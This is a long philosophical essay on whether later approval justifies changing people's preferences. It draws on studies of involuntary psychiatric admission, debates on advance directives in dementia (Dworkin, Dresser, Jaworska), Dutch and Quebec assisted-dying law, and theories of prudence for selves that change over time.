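If a government changes people's values and then cites their new values to justify the change, its argument is circular. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes Sunstein as accepting that a nudge can leave people "happy and possibly grateful" even if they didn't want it in advance. Such a change may still be good, since a good music teacher also gives pupils the taste by which they later judge the lessons. But we need evidence other than people's later approval to determine whether it was.

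### Three checks on the approval

One check is for the government to describe the training to school leavers beforehand, tell them that most recruits end up valuing discipline more, and ask whether they would trust that later opinion. The person has to accept in advance that their later self will be a good judge. Jessica did something like this when she asked Clayton to push her. Correctly predicting the approval isn't enough, because a competent brainwasher could do that too. A school leaver who expects to like the training eventually, and is worried by that, has given the government a reason not to train them.

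We can also check whether people still approve after learning how their approval came about. The recruits could be told that the government chose the default to enrol them, and that people who stay out are just as content. Some might then feel that the army had manipulated them, while others might still say that they like being fit and having friends they can rely on. If recruits withdraw their approval at this point, it was poor evidence. Approval that lasts is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because the recruits, like Ellen, will be judging by the values they were given.

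The third check is to compare people who were nudged with people who weren't. If 90% of recruits are glad they joined and 90% of those who stayed out are glad they didn't, the first figure is no reason to prefer joining. The recruits' approval would be more informative if many of those left alone wished they had joined. Harman thinks even this may not be decisive, because some people might reasonably regret the better choice. The government would do better to compare the two groups on things that both value, such as health or having close friends.

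It would be a mistake to compare how strongly the two groups approve, because a worse choice can produce stronger approval. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely managing. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. But if she had the child, she would be passionately glad she had, whereas if she didn't, she would be mildly glad to have been prudent.

This also affects whom to ask for advice before a transformative choice. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child can rely on what others tell her about parenthood. It then considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they may think about how glad they are that their children exist without noticing that this gladness would be reasonable even if having them had not been the better choice. It would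 help to ask parents about particular things, such as sleep, money and their marriages, rather than whether they are glad.

### What patients say after involuntary admission

Psychiatrists have long relied on the prediction that patients who refuse to go into hospital will change their minds once treatment has helped, and may even be grateful. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory. Researchers can test it by asking patients after treatment.

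Gardner and colleagues (*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, 1999) interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. About a third of the patients were there involuntarily. The researchers interviewed 270 of them again a few weeks after discharge, when none was legally required to have treatment. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had originally thought they needed it had changed their minds.

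This supports the prediction that many patients will revise their view. Better mood alone doesn't seem to explain the change, because it should have made patients look back more kindly on everything. But they felt just as coerced as they had at the start, were no more likely to call the process fair, and had much the same feelings about their admission. Gardner and colleagues concluded that coerced patients didn't appear to be grateful, even if they later accepted that they had needed treatment. Cowart's attitude to his doctors may therefore be quite common.

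The 52% also includes people who came in voluntarily despite thinking they didn't need to. The "thank you" theory is supposed to be about patients whose refusals doctors overrode, meaning those who were committed and thought at the time that they didn't need hospital. Of these, 61% still thought so at follow-up.

In the largest study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in eleven European countries within a week of admission. They reached 1,809 of them after one month and 1,613 after three. Patients rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted anything above 5 as approval. Overall, 55% approved after one month and 63% after three, but the share at three months ranged from 46% to 86% across countries. After three months, 24%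 of patients gave a 10 and 13% gave a 0.

The researchers interviewed only about half of the eligible patients, and by three months they had lost nearly a third of that half, so the 63% describes roughly a third of the patients they set out to study. The true figure could be anywhere from about 22%, if everyone they missed disapproved, to about 87%, if everyone they missed approved. Neither extreme is likely, since the patients they followed up resembled the original group in age, sex, diagnosis and a few other respects. But patients who were angry about being locked up may well have refused to talk to a researcher, and those comparisons would not reveal it.

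It is also unclear why countries differed so much. Patients tended to be more positive where the law protected them better, as in Slovakia and Germany, and were most negative in England. Priebe and colleagues call this legal explanation speculative, because standards of care and ways of answering questionnaires also differ between countries. The study covered only one to five hospitals in each country, though results were similar at 20 other English hospitals, where 50% of patients approved at three months.

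If the 63% figure is right, a doctor who admits 100 such patients can expect about 63 to approve later and 37 not to, without knowing which. The severity of symptoms at admission didn't help predict approval once the researchers allowed for other factors. Chwang's defence of subsequent consent requires a *high* expectation that the person won't mind, and odds of less than two to one hardly seem enough to override someone's refusal. The figure might still support the more modest claim that admission is good for most of these patients. Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who thought that later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but may show that doctors were right not to give that refusal too much weight.

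Even that claim depends on what patients take the question to mean. Priebe and colleagues asked, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" The question doesn't mention force, so a patient might answer "right" because she needed treatment, yet still think staff should never have held her down. Her answer might also depend on whether she is comparing the hospital with no help at all or with a gentler kind of help. In interviews by Katsakou and colleagues (2011), patients with mixed views thought hospital had prevented further harm, but that support at home or a shorter, voluntary stay might have been enough.

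*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016) covers ten European countries and reports an almost identical approval rate of 62.6% at three months, but it seems to include many of the same patients, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. Among patients who had received forced medication, 57.7% approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for other differences between the patients, but staff may have used force mainly on those who objected most, who would have been less likely to approve anyway.

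*Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023) found that two thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been there. Those with good "insight" were more likely to be pleased. This is unsurprising, because insight in psychiatry partly means agreeing that you are ill and need treatment. If patients learn on the ward to describe themselves as staff do, their approval may be partly a product of the admission, much as the recruits' approval was a product of the army.

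Smaller studies fit this pattern but add little weight. In a Japanese web survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services* (2018), 68% of people whose latest admission had been on a governor's order thought it had been necessary, but that was only 19 people. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) reports on interviews in which many patients accepted in retrospect that inpatient or compulsory care had been necessary, particularly for their nutrition, though they viewed it negatively overall. *Coercion in psychiatric care* (2010) cites a study in which 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients said that they had been violated as a person.

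None of these studies compares patients with similar people whom doctors left alone. Priebe and colleagues note that there may be ethical and practical reasons not to run randomised trials of involuntary admission. But researchers could interview people who only just fell short of the legal criteria and went home, and ask whether they wish someone had stepped in. The approval of those who were admitted would be more convincing if most said yes, and less convincing if most were relieved that nobody had.

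Hospitals that want to learn from patients' later views could also ask them better questions, such as whether they would have been worse off without treatment, whether something gentler would have worked, and whether staff were entitled to overrule them. Cowart would presumably have said yes to the first question, but he said staff were not entitled to overrule him.

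## When illness changes the person who gave the instruction

Cowart recovered well enough to say what he thought of his doctors, but people with advancing dementia don't recover, so nobody can ask them later whether their doctors chose well. They also can't revise a directive between episodes, as patients with bipolar disorder can. A woman might write an instruction at 60 that a doctor first needs at 75, when she has forgotten writing it and cares about few of the same things. The doctor has to decide whether it is still *her* instruction.

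### How much of a person has to last

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of what links a person at one time to a person at another in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He started from direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. Two stages of a life are more or less *connected* depending on how many of these links hold between them. Parfit called a connection strong if it has at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections.

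Over long periods, a person can stay continuous with her earlier self while losing most of her connections to it. Suppose a healthy woman has 100 links to herself at 60 and loses a tenth of the remaining ones each year, though nobody can really count such links. Each year she is still strongly connected to herself the year before, so at 75 she is continuous with the woman she was at 60, but only about 21 of the original links survive. Dementia can destroy the links much faster, and in its late stages it may end the continuity too.

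Parfit thought that these relations are what matters in survival, and that an old commitment might weaken as they weaken. His example is a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists.

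In middle age, he does ask. A person who receives a promise can normally release whoever made it. But Parfit thinks the wife can plausibly believe that she made her promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her on the young man's behalf.

This way of thinking can also undermine the young man's plan. If the middle-aged man is someone else, the land is his, and the young socialist gave away property he never owned. Similarly, if a woman with dementia is a different person, the woman who wrote the directive had no more right to refuse antibiotics for her than for a stranger.

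The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1988 that illness will rarely replace one person with another. We usually think people survive a great deal of psychological loss. If so, damage severe enough to end someone's identity will probably also destroy the abilities that make someone a person, leaving no second person whose rights the directive could violate. But the patient may still feel pain and enjoy her lunch, so the doctor needs another way to decide how much her present experience counts.

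Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that we treat ourselves as one agent because we have to act, whether or not some deeper fact unites us. You have only one body, so if you want both to work and to swim at noon, you have to choose. Most things worth doing also take time. A student who starts a medical degree has to think of the future doctor as herself, or she can't make sense of what she is doing as training to be a doctor.

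On this view, the young Russian has the wrong attitude to his future. He predicts the loss of his ideals as if it were an illness, when keeping them is partly up to him. Korsgaard also thought the cause of a change matters. If you become very different through your own choices, you are still the author of your life, even if few of Parfit's links remain. A Russian who gives up socialism after years of reading and argument has changed in this way, but a patient with dementia has not.

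Korsgaard's argument explains why it makes sense to write a directive, but it is less useful to the doctor reading the directive, because a patient who can no longer plan doesn't need to see her life as a whole. *Prudence and Perdurance* starts from the opposing view that reasons to act belong to short-lived stages of a person, because a whole life contains too many contradictory desires to decide anything. It argues that each stage still has reason to promote the well-being of later ones. A stage normally can't benefit earlier ones, except, on some disputed theories of well-being, by satisfying desires they had. Whether that exception is real matters a great deal in Margo's case.

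### Margo's two sets of interests

In 1991, medical student Andrew Firlik described Margo, a patient in her mid-fifties with Alzheimer's disease whom he visited regularly. She never used his name. She said she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped from one day to the next. In art class she painted much the same picture every time. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

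In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added an imaginary directive to Margo's story. Suppose that, while competent, she had asked in writing not to be treated for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has such an illness, which doctors could cure.

Dworkin distinguished people's *experiential* interests from their *critical* interests. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in what people think makes their life as a whole good, such as being close to their children or doing work they are proud of. Margo's sandwiches and paintings serve her experiential interests. But she may have thought that years of dependence would spoil the life she had made, and Dworkin held that she can still have this critical interest after she has forgotten it. Similarly,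 a man whose business partner secretly cheats him is worse off in a way he cares about, even if he never finds out.

His argument from autonomy leads to the same conclusion. He held that we respect people's choices because this lets them lead lives that express their own character. He denied that we do so mainly because people know best what is good for them, since we also respect choices they admit are bad for them, such as smoking. Margo can no longer make choices that express her character, so her present wishes don't have the authority that her earlier ones had. This requires a stronger form of precedent autonomy than P's directive did, because Margo will never be competent again.

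Dworkin accepted that people might find it unforgivable to let someone die when she plainly enjoys her life. He thought this could be a reason not to follow the directive, but that ignoring it would still violate Margo's autonomy.

The lawyer and bioethicist Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people have the kind of life plan Dworkin described, since many take things as they come. She also questioned whether the earlier Margo knew enough. Before a competent patient refuses treatment, a doctor is supposed to explain what the refusal will mean, but people can write a directive without talking to anyone. They may imagine dementia as constant humiliation and not consider that they might be content. A competent person can also change her mind as an illness progresses, but by the time Margo discovers that life with dementia is pleasant, she can no longer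 amend her directive.

These objections are stronger against some directives than others. A woman who nursed her mother through ten years of Alzheimer's and rewrote her directive every spring knew a good deal about what she was refusing, while someone who ticked a box at a solicitor's office may have known very little. But even the daughter had only seen dementia in someone else. She can't have had P's kind of experience, because nobody recovers from advanced dementia to write a directive.

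Dresser thinks Margo's doctors should mainly consider what treatment would be like for her now. This view also has a drawback. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian with dementia happily eats the ham on another resident's plate. If only her present experience counts, the nursing home may as well order ham for her. Many people would hesitate to do that, which suggests that they give some weight to her earlier values. But she would lose very little by eating something else, whereas Margo would die if her doctors followed her directive.

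In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argued that both sides underestimate many patients. Dworkin assumed that people with dementia lose their say because they can't see their life as a whole. Jaworska replied that a person can value something without doing that. Someone who merely wants a cigarette might be glad if the craving stopped, but someone who values her friendships would think it a mistake to stop caring about them, and she judges herself partly by how good a friend she is. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a retired scientist with Alzheimer's, who thought little of the games at his day centre but was proud to help a psychologist with his research.

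Patients like Dr B may be unable to work out how to get what they value. Jaworska thinks others should help them do this, as they would help a person who could no longer walk. On her argument, patients' present wishes have an authority that doesn't depend on pleasure. The argument doesn't cover patients who have lost the ability to value anything, and it's unclear from Firlik's account whether Margo was one of them.

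### A directive refusing antibiotics

Suppose Margo has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, but she refused them in her directive. When her doctor asks what she wants, she doesn't understand the question, but she smiles and holds out her arm for the drip.

If the doctor follows Dworkin, he will keep Margo comfortable and withhold the antibiotics, after checking that the directive is genuine and covers this situation. If he follows Dresser, he will treat her, because the treatment is a small burden and she is likely to have many more pleasant days. If he follows Jaworska, he will first ask the staff what Margo seems to care about. If she is proud of her paintings and upset when someone damages them, she may still value painting, and he should treat her so she can keep doing it. If she only enjoys the colours, Jaworska's argument gives him no reason to set the directive aside,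 and he has to choose between Dworkin and Dresser.

The case of a second patient tests whether people hold these views consistently. He asked in writing for every treatment that might prolong his life, but he is now frightened and in pain, and cries whenever a nurse touches him. The table shows what each view implies for both patients.

| View | Contented patient who refused antibiotics | Distressed patient who asked for everything |
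|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Withhold them | Treat, unless there are strong reasons against it |
| Dresser | Give them | Stop treatments that hurt more than they help |
| Jaworska | Give them if the patient still values something that living on would serve | Stop if he still values something that treatment prevents; otherwise her argument doesn't decide |

Some people want to give Margo antibiotics because she is happy, but would go on treating the second patient because he asked for it. They aren't following any of the three views consistently. They may simply prefer to keep people alive, whatever the patient wanted earlier or experiences now.

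### When people say "she's not the same person"

Relatives often say that someone with dementia is not the person they knew, and psychologists have studied why. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants about people who had lost or changed one mental feature. In one story, a man had part of his brain replaced after a car accident and, depending on the version, lost his memories of his life, his ability to recognise objects, his moral conscience or something else. Participants were more likely to think that he was no longer the same person if he had lost his conscience than if he had lost his memories or any of the other features.

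Strohminger and Nichols then studied real patients in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). They surveyed 248 people close to someone with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia (which often damages social and moral behaviour early on) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, which mainly affects movement). They asked, for example, whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Respondents saw the most change in patients with frontotemporal dementia and the least in those with ALS. Changes in moral traits predicted these judgements best, while memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers took other symptoms into account.

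Whether people think someone is still the same person also depends on whether he changed for better or worse. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia told some participants about a kind man who became cruel after a brain injury, and others about a cruel man who became kind. Although the two changes were equally large, participants were more inclined to say that the man who became cruel was not the same person.

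These results fit the young Russian's plea, since he wanted his wife to regard him as gone if he lost his ideals, not if he lost his memory. They also suggest that her answer might depend on her politics. A socialist might think the middle-aged landowner had been corrupted into a different person, while a conservative might think he was still her husband and had matured.

But the studies don't show that anyone has literally ceased to exist. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom pointed out in 2018 that people use "not the same person" to mean that someone has changed a great deal. A wife who says it about her husband doesn't think he has died. In the survey of relatives, the same person also reported both the patient's moral change and the patient's loss of identity, so someone worn out by caring might have given bleak answers to both questions.

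Suppose doctors followed a directive only when most people would judge the patient to be the same person who wrote it. Margo has forgotten nearly everything but is still gentle, so most people would probably call her the same person, and doctors would follow her directive and withhold antibiotics. If she had become spiteful, fewer people would call her the same person and doctors would give her the antibiotics, though it is hard to see why spite should make that difference. The studies are more useful as a warning that a son who feels his mother has already gone may find it easier to let doctors follow her directive. Staff should ask him what she is like now as well as what she used to say.

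### The Dutch case

The Netherlands has allowed euthanasia by law since 2002. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) explain in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* that patients must ask freely, after careful thought and with a proper understanding of their situation. Their suffering must also be unbearable, with no prospect of improvement and no reasonable alternative. A second, independent doctor has to see the patient and agree, and a committee reviews every case afterwards. The law also lets a doctor act on a written request that a patient made while competent, if she can no longer express her will.

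In 2016, a nursing-home doctor used this rule for a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's. The woman had written that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to go into a home for people with dementia. In a later version, she wrote that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right, which made it unclear whether she still had to ask for it. In the home, she was often distressed and said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it was too soon.

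The doctor decided that the woman no longer understood what euthanasia was and didn't tell her what would happen. She put a sedative in the woman's coffee. When the doctor began to inject the lethal drug, the woman sat up, and relatives held her while the doctor finished.

The review committee found that the doctor had not met the legal criteria. A disciplinary tribunal gave her a warning, but a criminal court in The Hague cleared her in 2019. Both rulings then went to the Dutch Supreme Court so that it could clarify the law. In April 2020, the court ruled that a doctor may follow an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia if all the usual criteria are met. It let the criminal ruling stand and set aside the disciplinary one.

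The court said the patient must have specifically requested euthanasia for a situation in which she can no longer express her will. But it said the doctor doesn't have to follow the literal wording of her request, and may consider what she told her family and doctors to work out what she meant.

The court requires doctors to consider how the patient behaves as well as what she wrote. They must not go ahead unless she seems to be suffering unbearably, however clear her request is. They also have to consider whether anything she says or does is a reason not to proceed, but if they expect her to react unpredictably, they may sedate her first. A patient who says "not yet" without understanding the question therefore does not legally withdraw her request, though her words may still be evidence about how bad her life is.

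The sedative is the hardest part to defend. It may have saved the woman from panic she couldn't make sense of. But if a patient's behaviour is evidence of whether doctors should go ahead, a secret sedative removes that evidence when they most need it. A doctor who plans to use one should first observe the patient at different times over many days and keep a written record that others can check.

Few doctors use the rule. Euthanasia accounted for 6% of all Dutch deaths in 2025, according to the review committees' figures in NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%; Fifth fewer mental health-related requests* (2026). NL Times' *Euthanasia for patients with dementia nearly triples since 2020* reports that 499 of the people who died by euthanasia had dementia, up from 170 in 2020.

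Hardly any of the 499 had already lost the capacity to decide. Live Action reports seven and *Netherlands 2025 euthanasia report* (Schadenberg, 2026) gives eleven, which is about 2% at most. Both counts come from groups that campaign against euthanasia. Most of the others seem to have acted early, like Jaap Breugem, a man with Alzheimer's who, according to NL Times, was trying to act before he lost legal capacity.

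Live Action also quotes Marcel Gigengack, a Dutch expert on geriatric care, on what a doctor has to see before giving euthanasia to a patient who can no longer decide. Hours of crying every day, or aggression that medication doesn't relieve, might qualify. But a patient who calmly watches television all day can't have euthanasia, whatever is in her directive.

### Quebec's advance requests

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical assistance in dying (MAID) since 30 October 2024, according to the legal information service Éducaloi. These requests are open to people with a serious and incurable disease that will leave them unable to consent. Elsewhere in Canada, people must still be able to consent at the time of an assisted death. The main complaint about this rule is that people who expect to lose capacity have to die earlier than they would like, according to CityNews' *Liberals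 set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026).

In Quebec, a person making an advance request for medical aid in dying must describe in detail the symptoms that should trigger it. The Government of Quebec's *Advance request for medical aid in dying* tells applicants that these symptoms will count as consent when they appear. Applicants get the form from a doctor or specialised nurse practitioner, and can name one or two trusted people to tell staff about the request and alert them to certain changes. These provisions address two problems with the Dutch psychiatric directives, which staff sometimes couldn't find or didn't know when to use.

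Demontigny, a Quebec woman, told Lethbridge News Now that her request mentions her ability to remember her children. Whether she remembers them is easy to observe, and remembering them is a critical interest in Dworkin's sense. But she could forget them and still be cheerful, so Quebec also requires that the patient be suffering when the request is carried out.

L'Appui's *Advance request for medical aid in dying*, a guide for carers, explains that people can withdraw or change a request as long as they are legally competent. Once they lose competence, they can't cancel the document, but they can still stop the procedure. According to Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Breaking down Bill C-41*, staff must respect any sign that the patient is refusing or resisting, whatever she asked for earlier. Staff may assess whether a movement is a refusal, since many people flinch when a needle goes in.

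It is too early to say how the scheme is working. The *Rapport annuel d'activités 2024-2025* from the Commission sur les soins de fin de vie counts 6,268 assisted deaths in Quebec in the year to March 2025, or 7.9% of all deaths, but its summary doesn't separate those that followed advance requests. Advance requests were available for only five months of that year, and someone who signs one soon after a diagnosis may not meet the request's conditions for years.

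Canada's federal criminal law also still prohibits the practice. Quebec's prosecutors have issued guidance for doctors, but *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026), a press release from AQDMD, a group that supports assisted dying, notes that some health professionals were still reluctant to act because they feared prosecution. On 27 October 2026, the federal government introduced Bill C-41, which would remove the ban in provinces that pass suitable laws. *Liberals cut off debate on Bill C-41*, from Rebel News, an outlet hostile to advance requests, reports that MPs passed the bill at second reading by 225 votes to 89 and sent it to committee, so its terms may still change.

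| | Netherlands | Quebec | Bill C-41, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must have written | A request for euthanasia that covers being unable to express their will | The symptoms that should trigger the request, after a diagnosis | The symptoms they expect to cause intolerable suffering, after a diagnosis |
| What must be true later | Unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement | The symptoms are present and the person is suffering | The symptoms keep recurring, the person is in advanced decline and is suffering |
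| If the patient resists | The doctor interprets the behaviour and may sedate the patient beforehand | Staff must stop, unless they judge that it was not a refusal | The practitioner must stop; if it is unclear, they must wait 30 days |

BLG's *Bill C-41* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that patients can refuse through words, sounds or gestures. If a gesture is unclear, a practitioner may try again after 30 days if the patient still meets the criteria. Waiting makes sense if the patient was merely startled. But if she pulls her arm away in October and leaves it still in November, it isn't obvious that her stillness shows what she wants. If practitioners can keep trying, she will probably be calm on one of the attempts eventually. A fairer rule might treat a second unclear reaction as a refusal.

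All three sets of rules should protect a contented patient like Margo from euthanasia. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) states that a person would have to be suffering intolerably at the time, even if every condition in the request were met. Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access* quotes Justice Minister Sean Fraser as saying patients who are still content with their lives would not qualify. These laws are therefore close to Dresser's view on ending a life.

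The law on refusing antibiotics can be closer to Dworkin's view. Gloeckler and colleagues found that in Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands, an advance refusal of non-psychiatric treatment is binding even if it may shorten the patient's life. Dutch law doesn't require anyone to assess a person's capacity when they write one. If Margo had refused antibiotics in advance, a Dutch doctor could therefore have to let her die of pneumonia while she was enjoying her days, although the doctor could not give her a lethal injection in the same circumstances.

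One defence of this difference is that refusing treatment only keeps other people away from your body, while requesting euthanasia means asking someone to kill you. That is a good reason to let competent people refuse whatever they like. It is less convincing for Margo, who is holding out her arm for the drip and doesn't want anyone kept away. Under Swiss law, doctors need not follow a directive if they have reasonable doubts about whether it reflects the patient's free will or *current* wishes. A Swiss doctor could argue that Margo's outstretched arm is grounds for such doubt, though someone who shares Dworkin's view would reply that she is only being friendly.

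## Weighing the preferences of a whole life

Margo's doctor could argue that one of her two wishes no longer had authority. In many other conflicts, both wishes are informed, competent and the person's own. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but recently lost all interest in music and decided to study particle physics. On the same day, some friends ask her to join their new band and a university offers her a place.

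Nobody may push Blandine into either life against her will, so her present wish settles what others are permitted to do. It is less clear what she has most reason to choose, or what a friend should advise. If she thinks about her life as a whole, her years of wanting to be a musician might seem to give her some reason to choose that life.

### Whether abandoned wishes count

Most people give old ambitions no weight. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a six-year-old boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller-coaster. If he hates roller-coasters by fifty, it would be absurd to put him on one for the sake of the boy he was. Brandt thought such cases cause trouble for the idea of giving people as much as possible of what they want over a lifetime, because what they want keeps changing, and he preferred to maximize their happiness instead.

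But there are other reasons to ignore the boy. He knew nothing about being fifty, and he probably assumed he would still like roller-coasters. Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* is harder to dismiss. A young man wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped caring about poetry. He has now stopped caring, but because his desire was not, in Parfit's terms, *conditional on its own persistence*, he can't say that it was only meant to apply while he still had it. It is still hard to believe that he has a reason to write poems.

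Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, uses the same distinction to separate real conflicts from apparent ones. Someone ordering a huge dinner may want to have dessert afterwards, but be too full to want it when the time comes. Skipping dessert doesn't go against the earlier wish, because the diner only wanted dessert if he would still feel like it. Bricker contrasts this with an author who has devoted his life to writing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. Just as he finishes it, he falls fatally ill and calmly decides that he doesn't care about fame. He can send the manuscript to a publisher or leave it where nobody will find it. When he was young, he would have said that his dying self shouldn't decide, so his earlier wish still opposes his present one.

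One reason to ignore an earlier wish is that the person has since changed their mind about what matters. People don't keep half-believing something just because they once believed it, and perhaps values work the same way. But if you expect to become greedy in old age and now think greed is a mistake, you could ignore those future wishes on the same grounds. Anyone who plans for their future wishes but ignores their past ones needs another reason for treating them differently.

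A second view is that only present desires count. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, traces this idea to David Hume. Once a person knows their options and the likely results, their desires determine what it is rational for them to do, and those desires can change over time. On this view, Blandine should study physics, and the author should leave his manuscript in the drawer. But it also implies that a woman of twenty-five who doesn't care what happens to her at seventy has no reason to save for a pension.

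On a third view, which Dorsey defends, something benefits a person at a given time only if they want it at that time. The woman's wishes at seventy therefore count once she is seventy, and abandoned wishes don't count. But suppose the author had never changed his mind. His fame would still arrive when he was dead and wanted nothing, so it seems it couldn't benefit him then. Some people will accept this, since it is hard to see how anything could benefit the dead. Others will think that a man who spent his life on a book has something to gain from its success.

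### An average over a lifetime

Bricker would count all of a person's past, present and future wishes, except those that are conditional on persisting. He is asking what would make a life go best by the person's own standards, and doesn't claim that it is irrational to do anything else. Those standards change, and an old man may be disgusted by the goals he spent his youth achieving. Bricker thinks we need a compromise between the young man's satisfaction and the old man's disgust, because neither is enough to judge his life by.

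His compromise is to score a life by averaging the ratings the person gives it at each moment from birth to death. Each rating covers the *whole* life, including the parts that are over or still to come.

Bricker averages a person's ratings over their life because adding them up would favour a longer life even if the person never wanted the extra time. Suppose a man with incurable cancer will live to 51 if he lets the disease run its course, or to 50 if he ends his life now. He has always thought a final year of decline worthless. Every year, he rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter one at 101. The longer life has the higher total, at 51 × 100 = 5,100 against 50 × 101 = 5,050. But the shorter life, which he prefers, has the higher average, at 101 against 100.

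An average can also give past preferences a great deal of weight. If the author wanted fame for forty years and changed his mind a day before dying, his new wish would have to be nearly 15,000 times as strong as the old one to outweigh it. Bricker also describes a *future-directed* kind of prudence, which ignores past wishes, and says his method could be adapted to it. On that version, the author may leave his book unpublished.

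### Judging each life by the person who leads it

The average doesn't yet settle which values to use when a choice will change them. Bricker imagines a would-be philosopher who must choose between his only job offer, in rural Wyoming, and driving a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of the country, and would go on hating it as a taxi driver. If he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be far more satisfied with his life than he would have been as a taxi driver.

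If we judge both lives by the taxi driver's values, he was right to stay in New York. But judging a choice by the values it produces can give terrible results. Bricker imagines a pill that makes someone the willing slave of a wicked master. The slave's life is miserable even by his own standards, but the pill also makes him prefer whatever happens to anything that might have happened, so he would judge that he had chosen well. Bricker's solution is to ask how satisfied the person leading each life would be with it, and compare the answers. The slave is miserable and the free man isn't, so taking the pill was a mistake. By the same method, the philosopher should move to Wyoming.

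Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, applies a similar idea to a choice you will regret either way. You will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. Marrying would raise your standards for marriage so high that your own could not meet them. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, represents such cases with grids of numbers, one of which fits the marriage case. A positive number means you like a life, a negative number means you dislike it, and zero means you don't care either way.

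| What you do | How you would rate married life | How you would rate single life |
|---|---|---|
| Marry | −2 | 0 |
| Stay single | 8 | 6 |

Going by the preference you end up with doesn't help you choose, because whichever life you pick, the other will seem better. Averaging the scores for each life doesn't help either, since both get 3. Bykvist would compare only the −2 you would give married life while married with the 6 you would give single life while single. On his view, you should stay single, even though you will think you are missing something. He ignores the 8 you would give married life while single, because you would not be living that life. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for you.

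This is convincing when the outsider's view is just uninformed enthusiasm, but less obvious when both possible selves agree. Suppose you would prefer being married whether or not you married. If you married, you would hate your life but think single life even worse, and if you stayed single, you would love your life but think marriage even better. Bykvist would still tell you to stay single. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, broadly agrees that you should create whichever future self would be better off, but suspects that Bykvist finds this case obvious because Bykvist gives no weight to comparisons between lives.

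Bykvist has an argument for leaving such comparisons out. Suppose one life is better for you than another whenever you would prefer it no matter which of the two you led. With three possible lives, the first could then be better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, so you would have no best life to choose. This could happen even if you would rank the lives consistently in each of them.

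McKerlie also describes someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed his best ideas. His regret surely makes his life worse. Bykvist agrees, but replies that a person's rating of their whole life already includes it. If we know how the man feels about a life with both this career and this regret, subtracting something for the regret would count it twice. But if an unmarried person thinks that marriage would have been better and feels no regret, Bykvist doesn't see how the thought makes their life worse.

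His method also has to handle the case of Harman's Mary. She would be glad she had a fifth child, which would seem to count in favour of having it, even though the whole family would be worse off. Bykvist could reply that we should ask how she rates her whole life, including the exhaustion and the lack of money, and not only how she feels about the child. That may lower her rating, but a mother who loves her fifth child might refuse to give a low rating to any life with that child in it.

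### Wanting what you will get

Under the method Bricker and Bykvist share, people do better if their wishes are easy to satisfy. Bricker accepts that prudence includes the instruction "Make your preferences conform to the world!" as well as the reverse, which sounds sensible for someone learning to like Wyoming. But he also imagines a complacency pill that makes people completely satisfied with their lives, whatever happens to them. People who don't take it find it abhorrent, but those who do would rate their lives more highly than they otherwise would, so the method seems to imply that everyone should take it.

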